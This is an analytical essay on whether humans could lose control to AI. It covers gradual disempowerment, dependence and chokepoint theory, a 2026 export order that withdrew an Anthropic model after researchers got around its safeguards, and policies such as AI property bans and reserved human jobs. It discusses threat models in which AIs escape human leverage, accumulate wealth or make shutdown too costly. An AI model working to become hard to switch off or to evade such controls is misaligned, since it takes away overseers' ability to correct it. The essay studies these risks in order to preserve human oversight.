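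AIs have a reason to keep trading with people whose work they need, but having to pay people rent is a reason to stop. Trade alone therefore protects people best while they do work that AIs can't easily replace or force them to do, and AIs expect to be around long enough to benefit from continued trade. Power also has to shift slowly enough that neither side wants to strike early. Once AIs no longer needed human work, people would have to live off what they owned, and they could keep it only as long as AIs would lose more by taking it than by paying for it.

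## How humans could lose control without any separation

People could lose control even if AIs obeyed every law and never left the human economy, because much of people's influence comes from being useful. A government that relies on income tax wants its citizens to be healthy and educated, and a general whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has to care what those soldiers think. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, governments and companies would have less reason to please people.

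Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events without any sudden jump in what AI can do or any plot by AIs to seize power. They think the loss could become permanent and might end in extinction.

### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people things they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than these deliberate efforts, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could work without people.

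In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and household spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell what people want because people have wages to spend. AI could break this link by replacing workers. Firms that had humans check every decision would lose business to firms that didn't. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. If students expected AI to take over a profession, fewer would train for it, so employers would need AI even more.

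People might still get richer. If wages fell from 60% of an output of 100 to 10% of an output of 1,000, workers would earn 100 instead of 60, though they would have much less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI firms outbid them for land and energy. If a family spent a third of its income on food, housing and heating, and those prices rose tenfold while its income only doubled, it could no longer afford them.

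The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police who could refuse orders or stand aside during a coup. AI could replace the police and predict protests before they grew. People might keep voting while AIs drafted the laws and advised politicians on which to pass.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out. AIs could pass on ideas without suffering the consequences. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody, hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

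Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state might not make up for a failing economy, because AI companies could use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. Taxing AI firms to pay everyone an income could also create a new weakness. People could buy food, but they would depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

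This explains how losses could spread from one system to another, but doesn't show that they must. Voters who still controlled the state could also use it to protect their place in the economy.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They say that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Once AI brought in the money, organisations would no longer profit from investing in people.

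Suppose schooling costs a government $120,000 per child and raises the taxes the child later pays by $200,000, so it more than pays for itself. If AI cut the value of the child's future work by 90%, the extra tax would be only $20,000. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine doubt that anyone powerful would have a reason to fund the schools.

Drago and Laine compare this with countries that depend on oil, whose governments already get much of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see a rise in that share towards the oil states' figures as a sign of the curse.

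Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two long-standing autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare when they need to do so to stay in power. If so, AI could do more harm by protecting rulers from revolt than by providing them with revenue.

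### What oil does to democracy

Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reported that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, though the link varied between regions. According to Ross, the most reliable finding is that oil helps autocracies survive. There is less evidence that it destroys democracies, and researchers disagree about how it has these effects.

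Others doubt that the curse is general. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014, and found that the curse appeared only when the institutions those countries already had were ignored. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the problem is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped some new democracies elsewhere to last.

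This evidence is more reassuring for existing democracies than the name "intelligence curse" suggests. Norway held free elections long before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy since. But every oil state still needs soldiers, police and clerks, so the research covers only governments that need their taxpayers less, not ones that need hardly anyone.

### Models and a test

Recent economic models show how people could fall behind in an economy that was doing well. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, workers' share of income is higher than the share that would maximise their wages. A new technology that reduced their share could therefore raise their pay. For example, workers would earn 60 from a 60% share of an output of 100, but 70 from a 50% share of an output of 140. This result assumes competitive markets. The paper also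 warns that democracies could become unstable if workers own little capital.

In one simulation from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises the amount of capital by 63% and total consumption by 18%. Yet people with few skills and little wealth consume less than they would have without automation.

*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) simulates a shift of economic power to capital that AI controls. The shift speeds up and then levels off. It takes longer if production needs labour and machines in fixed proportions, and taxes or cooperative ownership limit it. Because the results depend heavily on the assumed form of production, the simulation is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting what will happen.

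Current AI use also provides some evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. They looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

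Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages word for word. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, and users liked them more than the average conversation. The kinds of people who gave feedback may have changed, so the increase is hard to interpret.

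The ratings support the claim that people may prefer AIs that make them less independent, which is one step in the argument for gradual disempowerment. But the study measures only what might happen to individuals, not whether companies or governments have become less responsive to people.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that might stop them. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise against AI long before it can replace them, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if its customers all withdraw their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI.

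This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but resistance might come too late. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people would have the most power to resist early on, before they had lost much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between having little influence and having no realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment would be permanent only if both were true.

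Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that most people might lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to what they cost to run, or governments could tax it. The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AIs whether those people were about to lose power, and agree on a response.

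In rough notes, Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This offers little reassurance to most people, because they would lose their influence whether it went to AIs or to a few dozen other humans.

Kulveit replied that leaders often serve the institutions they appear to run. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king can't decide how to spend them. Similarly, an AI loyal to a ministry might not be loyal to the minister. A reader objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline, since their opponents beheaded Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688.

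Another defender of the thesis imagined two rival teams of humans and AIs. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that humans must stay in charge. If human oversight makes a team any less powerful, the first team wins, and its humans no longer decide anything. The size of the disadvantage matters a great deal. If oversight reduced the second team's size by 1% each year, the first would be only about 11% larger after ten years, which might leave time to agree on rules for both. If the reduction were a sixth each year, the first would be six times as large.

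Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing scenario in which everyone loses power. In it, about 20 AI companies compete, and people come to accept AIs spending some resources on their own goals. Most users choose AIs that play down the danger, while those who object use AI less and fall behind. Davidson found this more plausible than expected, but it requires AIs to stay slightly misaligned for years even though millions of them are working on alignment. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic and treats gradual disempowerment as the default even if AIs do what their users want.

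### Living like pensioners

Retired people live well without working, and Patel thinks humanity could do the same. Patel estimates that roughly 20% of a six-figure salary in the United States goes to old people, most of whom the earner will never meet. Workers pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. AIs might put up with human taxes for the same reason, as long as they weren't too high. Tax rates could be very low if the AI sector were many times the size of the human economy.

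Matthew Barnett also expects people to retire comfortably and live on property, investments and welfare. But he thinks that AIs, together with humans who have upgraded their minds, will peacefully gain most of the wealth and political influence. He therefore largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that ordinary humans would lose control. His main disagreement with them is that he thinks the law would still protect people.

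Pensioners show that people can keep political power after they stop working. But pensioners vote in large numbers, many workers have retired parents, and nearly all workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs won't expect to become human. A single bad law can also hurt people who live entirely on property and welfare more, because they can't go back to work if they lose their income.

### What happened to the aristocrats

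David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a less comforting comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the same history to argue that owning capital won't keep humans in charge. The aristocrats' wealth was in land, but the fastest growth was in factories and railways. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy a share. Even careful investors can't buy into every new company, and each round of growth leaves some of the wealth with newcomers.

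Small losses add up. If humans start with all the wealth and keep a fraction k of their share each time total wealth doubles, their share after n doublings is kⁿ. After ten doublings, total wealth is 1,024 times as large, and humans have:

| Fraction of their share that humans keep at each doubling | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 926 times |
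| 90% | 35% | 357 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | the same |

In the middle row, people are hundreds of times richer but own only about a third of everything.

However, the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were human. Humanity as a whole would lose its share only if the newcomers were AIs that could keep what they earned. Davidson sees no competitive reason to allow that, since owners could let AIs invest for them without supervision and still keep the profits. Millidge agrees that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent AIs, but thinks they could arise through mistakes, malice or slowly increasing autonomy. The law might also change. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AIs and considers the objection that these would accumulate resources. It answers that the gains from automation will go somewhere anyway, and that protection against most kinds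 of disempowerment has to be political.

Millidge also argues that shareholders have little control over the companies they own. Managers know far more about the business than shareholders do, and investors with shares in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any one of them. With AI managers, this gap in knowledge would be much wider. People could own every share in an automated network of mines and factories and still be unable to tell whether its managers were serving them.

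Critics of Patel's comparison add that groups who lose their economic power rarely keep their political power. European aristocrats kept theirs for a long time. Farming fell from about a third of British national income in 1801 to less than a tenth in 1901, but the House of Lords could still veto most laws until 1911. In Prussia, landowners dominated the army and government until 1918, and used their influence to get tariffs on foreign grain. So political power can outlast economic power by decades and slow a group's economic decline, but these aristocrats eventually lost most of both.

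It is unclear how long people would keep political power in a much faster economy. British output doubled roughly three times in the nineteenth century. If output doubled every year, the same growth would take three years. But if political power depends more on elections and human lifetimes than on growth, people might keep it through many more doublings. The fate of aristocrats who lost power also varied. Many in Britain stayed rich, as Barnett would predict, while revolutionaries in France and Russia killed or drove out many aristocrats.

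### Is losing control bad in itself?

People who accept Barnett's forecast could still disagree about whether to welcome it. Erdil told Patel that many fears about AI are really fears of fast change, an idea he credited to Hanson. Besiroglu added that faster change among humans alone would also shift power, for example towards people who save more and take bigger risks. He also doubted that we could improve the distant future, just as somebody in the 1500s could hardly have known how to improve the world today.

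Patel answered that British abolitionists had changed the future by persuading people that slavery was wrong. Erdil thought that slavery ended mainly because industrial economies made it inefficient, and pointed out that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without British pressure. If Erdil is right, keeping control now may have little effect on what people or AIs value in a thousand years, but his argument is weaker as a reason to give up control over the next twenty years. Erdil also suggested building the capacity to intervene later if something went badly wrong, which is close to what human control means.

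Kulveit and colleagues think losing control would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it had chosen. They compare this situation to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who have little influence over the countries they live in.

Davidson thinks refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, because human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AIs might get people more of what they want. This is a good argument for delegating decisions, but a weaker one for doing so irreversibly. A patient gains a lot by trusting a good doctor and loses little by keeping the right to change doctors. Barnett's retirees might live well for centuries, but they would have no way to overrule the AIs running the legal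 system if those AIs ever decided to cut their pensions.

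## Which dependencies and rules would keep humans in control

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives power to the country that could more easily do without it. The other country is in a similar position to a patient who can't change doctors because there is no other doctor to go to. The economic historian Eichengreen credits the book with founding the field now known as geoeconomics.

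Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but trade with Bulgaria made up less than 2% of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but only Germany could credibly threaten to stop it. Similarly, people can threaten to withhold whatever AIs gain by trading with them, and AIs can threaten to withhold whatever people gain.

Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang turned Hirschman's idea into a measure. In a simplified version, a side's dependence is the share of its spending that goes to each import, divided by that import's trade elasticity θ and added up over all imports. A low θ means the import is hard to replace.

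Suppose AIs spend 5% of their income on chips from human-owned factories, with θ at 0.5. People spend 10% of theirs on AI services, but could easily go back to older methods, so θ is 5. The two sides' dependence is then

AIs: 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10

people: 0.10 / 5 = 0.02.

People have the advantage. But if AIs build their own chip factories, while people forget the older methods and θ for AI services falls to 0.5, the AIs' figure drops to zero and people's rises to 0.20, even though people spend as much on AI as before.

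In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman later criticised his own book for overlooking how hard a dependent country will work to escape its dependence while the dominant country is occupied with other matters. That should worry anyone who counts on AI's need for human suppliers. Misaligned AIs could put great effort into finding substitutes, and people might pay little attention until the AIs had succeeded.

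### Where people could cut AI off

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman added that power can come from a position in a network. If most of the world's payments or data pass through a few hubs, whoever controls a hub can watch the traffic or cut someone off. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging system based in Belgium. According to geopolx's *Weaponized Interdependence*, Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT under sanctions, and Iran could no longer collect payment for its oil through normal channels. The damage helped bring Iran to negotiate over its nuclear programme.

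Humans could use several chokepoints to control AI, and these work at very different speeds. Cutting the power to a data centre stops it within minutes, once any backup runs out. Stopping sales of new chips takes years to have much effect, because the old ones keep running. If chips lasted five years and owners had bought them at a steady rate, four-fifths would still work a year after sales ended. Stablecoin issuers can usually freeze the coins in an agent's wallet, but agents could switch to a cryptocurrency that has no issuer. Closing the courts to AIs would affect only those with contracts or property to protect.

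A chokepoint can also move from a model's developer to the chips that run the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it up. No company could then switch it off for everyone, so a government would have to target the chips.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

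The US government used one of these chokepoints on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two versions of its most capable model. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefence. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

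The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaw minor.

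Rozenshtein thought the department had most likely used a type of letter that immediately requires a company to get a licence, with no public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never before to restrict access to an AI model. It wasn't clear that using a model over the internet counted as an export.

The government's order stopped the AI system worldwide within hours. It also gave the government bargaining power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to future models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

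But a chokepoint for one company's model does not stop people from getting the same abilities from other models. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration of an attack as Fable. The essay *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar abilities elsewhere.

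Using the switch also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers, as Hirschman's later work would predict. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that other countries might decide not to build their future on American AI. A technology industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected global customers to find it harder to commit to buying American AI.

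The humans in control in June were a few American officials, and those customers had no say. Nadia Kadhim of the European research group Aithos told CX Today that European hospitals, energy providers and banks could lose services they need without notice or a right of appeal.

The US has since built a more permanent review system. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system of government review of models before release, and the Center for American Progress argues that the export order made that system voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published the framework by October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Secret rules may be enough to stop a model, but voters and courts can't easily check whether officials are using them well.

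### What the same order would cost later

The June order caused little disruption. Gartner observed that Fable had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it, and that Anthropic's other models were still running.

The Pentagon found it harder to give up a model it had used for longer. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that the military kept using Claude in the war, and that the department did not announce that it had stopped until October, more than a month after the deadline.

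Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that technicians can swap models in minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others stalled, and a technology chief at another federal agency planned to do the same, expecting a settlement before the deadline.

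A Pentagon memo also allowed exemptions for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists", as Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports. The rule was sensible in wartime, but it exempted the uses the military depended on most. If governments wrote every shutdown order this way, AI would stay on wherever people could no longer work without it.

All this was the cost of replacing one AI with another, since the Pentagon had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Stopping AI altogether would be far more expensive. Suppose AI did 30% of the work in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, and nobody could replace it. A shutdown as long as June's would cost

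0.30 × (19/365) × $30 trillion ≈ $470 billion.

If older models or people could do nine-tenths of that work, the cost would fall to about $47 billion. Neither figure includes patients who died or factories that stopped because the power grid had failed. An army at war might not be able to go even an hour without AI.

Thompson's argument about the stolen zinc applies here. People would order a shutdown only if they expected AI to do more than $470 billion of damage, so an AI could do a great deal of harm and still be too expensive to switch off.

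Governments could lower this cost in advance by requiring hospitals and grid operators to keep a rival company's model ready. A rival's model wouldn't help if it had the same fault, which is a serious possibility when companies train their models in similar ways. A hospital could also practise working without AI for one day a month. It would give up about 3% of the benefits of AI and find out which jobs its staff could no longer do. Competition would discourage such drills, though, because a hospital that skipped them would look more efficient until it had to work without AI.

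### Integration and separation compared

Some people might expect AI to be safest if it stayed inside the human economy, and others if people kept it outside. Each arrangement makes some parts of control easier and others harder:

| | Integration | Separate AI economy |
|---|---|---|
| What people can see | Suppliers, banks and tax offices see orders and payments | Mainly what crosses the border |
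| Leverage over AI | Strong while AIs need human suppliers | Weak, and almost none over a self-sufficient AI |
| Cost of stopping AI | High once hospitals, firms and armies rely on it | Low if people never came to rely on it |
| Spread of failures | Crashes and errors reach people quickly | Slower, and partly through owners' losses |

Integration gives people more ways to stop AI but also more reasons not to. By Hirschman's reasoning, people would be safest if AIs depended on them for something essential while people depended on AIs for very little. This was roughly the situation when the first chatbots came out. It is hard to maintain because people give up the benefits of AI for as long as they refuse to rely on it.

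The most dangerous case would be an AI enclave that bought almost nothing from people but ran their hospitals and power grids. Customers have leverage only if they can take their business elsewhere and the seller needs their money. If the enclave didn't need the money, it could threaten to stop serving people, and they would have nothing to threaten in return. Its trade figures might still look reassuring, because it would have thousands of human customers.

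### A border with exchange offices

Tomašev and colleagues propose deciding how open the border between AI agents and people should be, instead of letting the border form by accident. Agents could trade with one another in their own currency, which they could exchange for ordinary money only at certain points, with some human oversight.

Suppose the exchange offices could convert no more than $10 million a day without a person's approval. If a pricing error among the agents set off a panic, at most $10 million could leave on the first day, and officials would have time to find out what had happened. People who had invested in the agents' currency could still lose money.

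The "flash crash" of 2010 shows why such limits have to be in place beforehand. US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, too fast for people to work out why and agree on a response. A rule written in advance then automatically paused trading in one important futures market for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

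A border of this kind would be hard to maintain. Agents already pay each other in digital dollars, so a new currency would have to replace a system that works well for them. They could also barter, such as by swapping data for computing time. Tomašev and colleagues note that insulation depends on how much economic activity goes through the agents' markets. If most of it did, a crash in those markets would amount to a crash of the whole economy.

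No single actor controls how open the border is, so firms might open it even if all of them ended up worse off. Suppose each of 100 firms could gain $1 million a year by letting its agents trade outside the supervised exchanges. Each firm that did so would add $3 million a year to the expected cost of crashes, spread evenly over all 100. It would bear only $30,000 of that $3 million itself, so it would profit from going outside. If all 100 did, each would gain $1 million a year and lose $3 million. A law could solve this within one country, but firms abroad would still have the same incentive.

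Supervised exchanges would let officials bar an agent that had broken the rules, though they would make nobody richer. Losing access would hurt the agent as long as it needed dollars to buy chips or electricity.

### Whether AIs may own things

An AI that could own property might pay its own electricity bills and hire its own lawyers. Several American states have tried to prevent this. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies own things, sign contracts and sue. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AIs from owning property or managing a company.

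These laws ensure that a person or human-owned company legally owns everything an AI uses, so a court always has somebody to give orders to. But the owner might not understand the business or be able to run it. An owner who signs whatever the AI recommends is only formally in charge, and an AI that wanted to hide its dealings could pay people to act as owners.

Software may also be able to act through an ordinary company. A 2021 Wyoming law lets people register a company managed by an algorithm, as long as they can still update the software. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that in some states a founder could write a company agreement that puts software in charge and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers think a court would dissolve such a company. Either way, a ban on AI personhood does little by itself if AIs can run companies, which are already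 legal persons.

Allowing AIs to own property would give courts assets to seize, and Salib and Goldstein argue that it would also give AIs something to lose. But it would let AIs accumulate wealth that no human had a claim to. Suppose AIs owned 1% of all capital and reinvested all their returns, so that their holdings grew by 20% a year, while human owners spent half their returns and their holdings grew by 10%. AIs would own half of all capital after about 53 years. A legislature would have time to cap their holdings, but the AIs it had to negotiate with would keep getting richer.

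A ban on ownership by AIs therefore does more than ownership rights to keep people able to refuse, if people also enforce it against companies that AIs run in practice. Giving AIs ownership rights might bring people more trade and better pay, but each year with those rights in place would make it harder for people to refuse later.

### The fear of an "AI Somalia"

Patel warns that strict rules could drive AI development to an "AI Somalia", a country that barely taxes, controls or monitors AI. In the United States, for instance, the fifty states might each pass different rules, or voters might ban AI because it was taking their jobs. Explosive growth would then happen elsewhere, and the countries with strict rules would lose their say over the future.

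He adds that such a loss could be hard to undo. He says sub-Saharan Africa was richer per person than China in 1960, but China opened up sooner and built clusters of companies and skills that African countries couldn't copy today, even with ideal policies.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the rules slow growth and how far behind the lax country starts. If AI sectors of equal size grew by 50% a year in a lax country and 45% in a strict one, the lax country's would be about 40% larger after ten years. If strict rules cut growth to 20%, the lax country's sector would be more than nine times as large. But at those rates, a lax country that started with an AI sector a hundredth the size of the strict country's would still have less than a tenth of it after ten years, and would need about twenty years to catch up.

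A country with looser rules could catch up with the strict ones much sooner if companies moved there and took their chips with them. Those companies would need a lot of electricity and a steady supply of new chips, which the strict countries could refuse to sell. While people still own nearly all the computing power and capital, they can maintain fairly demanding rules, as long as the main chip-making countries agree on them.

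The events of June offer limited support for the warning. Some foreign buyers may have turned to other suppliers, but Anthropic stayed in the country, accepted the new conditions and was back in business within three weeks. A company with far more to lose from regulation might act differently.

Some people doubt that superintelligent AIs would obey human laws. Patel replies that the US government, with institutions designed in the eighteenth century, still governs Apple. A reader objected that the government has needed workers throughout Apple's history but would no longer need them under gradual disempowerment.

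Keeping growth at home would keep AI where domestic courts and police can act on it, and people need those institutions to enforce any refusal. But if every rule had to be mild enough to keep all AI companies from leaving, the companies would in effect decide how much people could ask for.

### Cheques or shares

In a June 2026 conversation with Patel, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed how people could live once AI had made their work less valuable. The simplest answer is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Imas worries that people would come to depend on these payments, which a new government could stop. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would have the same weakness.

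Under universal basic capital, everyone would instead own shares in the economy. A shareholder has a property right, which is usually harder to cancel than a benefit. It is hard, though, to choose which shares to give people. Patel asked what would happen if a government gave everyone shares in Anthropic, but an obscure robotics company then took over the market.

Trammell stressed that a government can decide how to raise the money separately from how to distribute the benefits. It could tax something broad, such as consumption, and buy shares at market prices to give to everyone. Trammell thought this would probably be better than seizing part of one company that happened to be famous, which could also deter investors. Patel worried that any new tax on capital would gradually rise, as income tax has.

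Shares would take longer than cash to help people. Suppose a country's 100 million adults spend $10 trillion a year, and a 5% consumption tax raises $500 billion. The government could immediately start paying each adult $5,000 a year in cash. If it instead bought them shares that paid 5% in dividends, the first year's purchases would bring each adult only $250 a year. After ten years of purchases, the dividends would reach $2,500 a year, leaving aside any growth in the shares' value. Imas therefore expects countries to need a mixture of measures, with cash for sudden job losses and capital for the long run.

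Tomašev and colleagues suggest sharing out bargaining power as well as income. Each person would receive the same amount of agent currency, which their AI assistant could use to bid for computing time, data and other shared resources. Ideally, nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But better assistants would bid more skilfully, and people who didn't want an assistant would need some other way to take part.

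Money alone doesn't give people the power to refuse anything, but shares can if they carry votes that can actually remove an AI manager. A government could hold the shares in a public fund with the staff to check what the managers were doing, but officials would then have much of the power that Imas wanted to keep from them.

Shared ownership also weakens human control in a way the economists didn't discuss. If most families lived on dividends from AI companies, an order to stop AI would cut their incomes the same day, and politicians would hesitate to give it. A separate reserve that could pay everyone for a year would make the order easier to give, but it would have to hold assets that kept their value when AI stopped, such as stockpiles of food and fuel.

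### Jobs reserved for people

People also need to be in a position to refuse. Laws could reserve certain jobs for them, including those of legislators, judges, jurors and the officers who can shut down a data centre. Imas noted that licences and legal responsibility already keep humans in some professions, whether or not a machine could do the work.

Trammell thinks such rules are transitional. Political systems have changed many times, from bands of hunter-gatherers to empires, and if AI-run governments became much more efficient than others, they would probably outcompete them. That pressure would vary a lot between jobs. A country can get by with slow courts, and many have kept juries for centuries although a single judge would be quicker. An army that waited for human approval might lose to one that didn't, unless both sides had agreed to wait.

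Reserving jobs for humans would help keep humans in control only if the people in those jobs could still do the work. A judge who has seen only an AI's summary, rather than the evidence itself, can refuse to sign the AI's recommendation but has little basis for deciding when to. Courts might therefore need to have judges decide some cases entirely without AI, even when that took longer and led to more mistakes.
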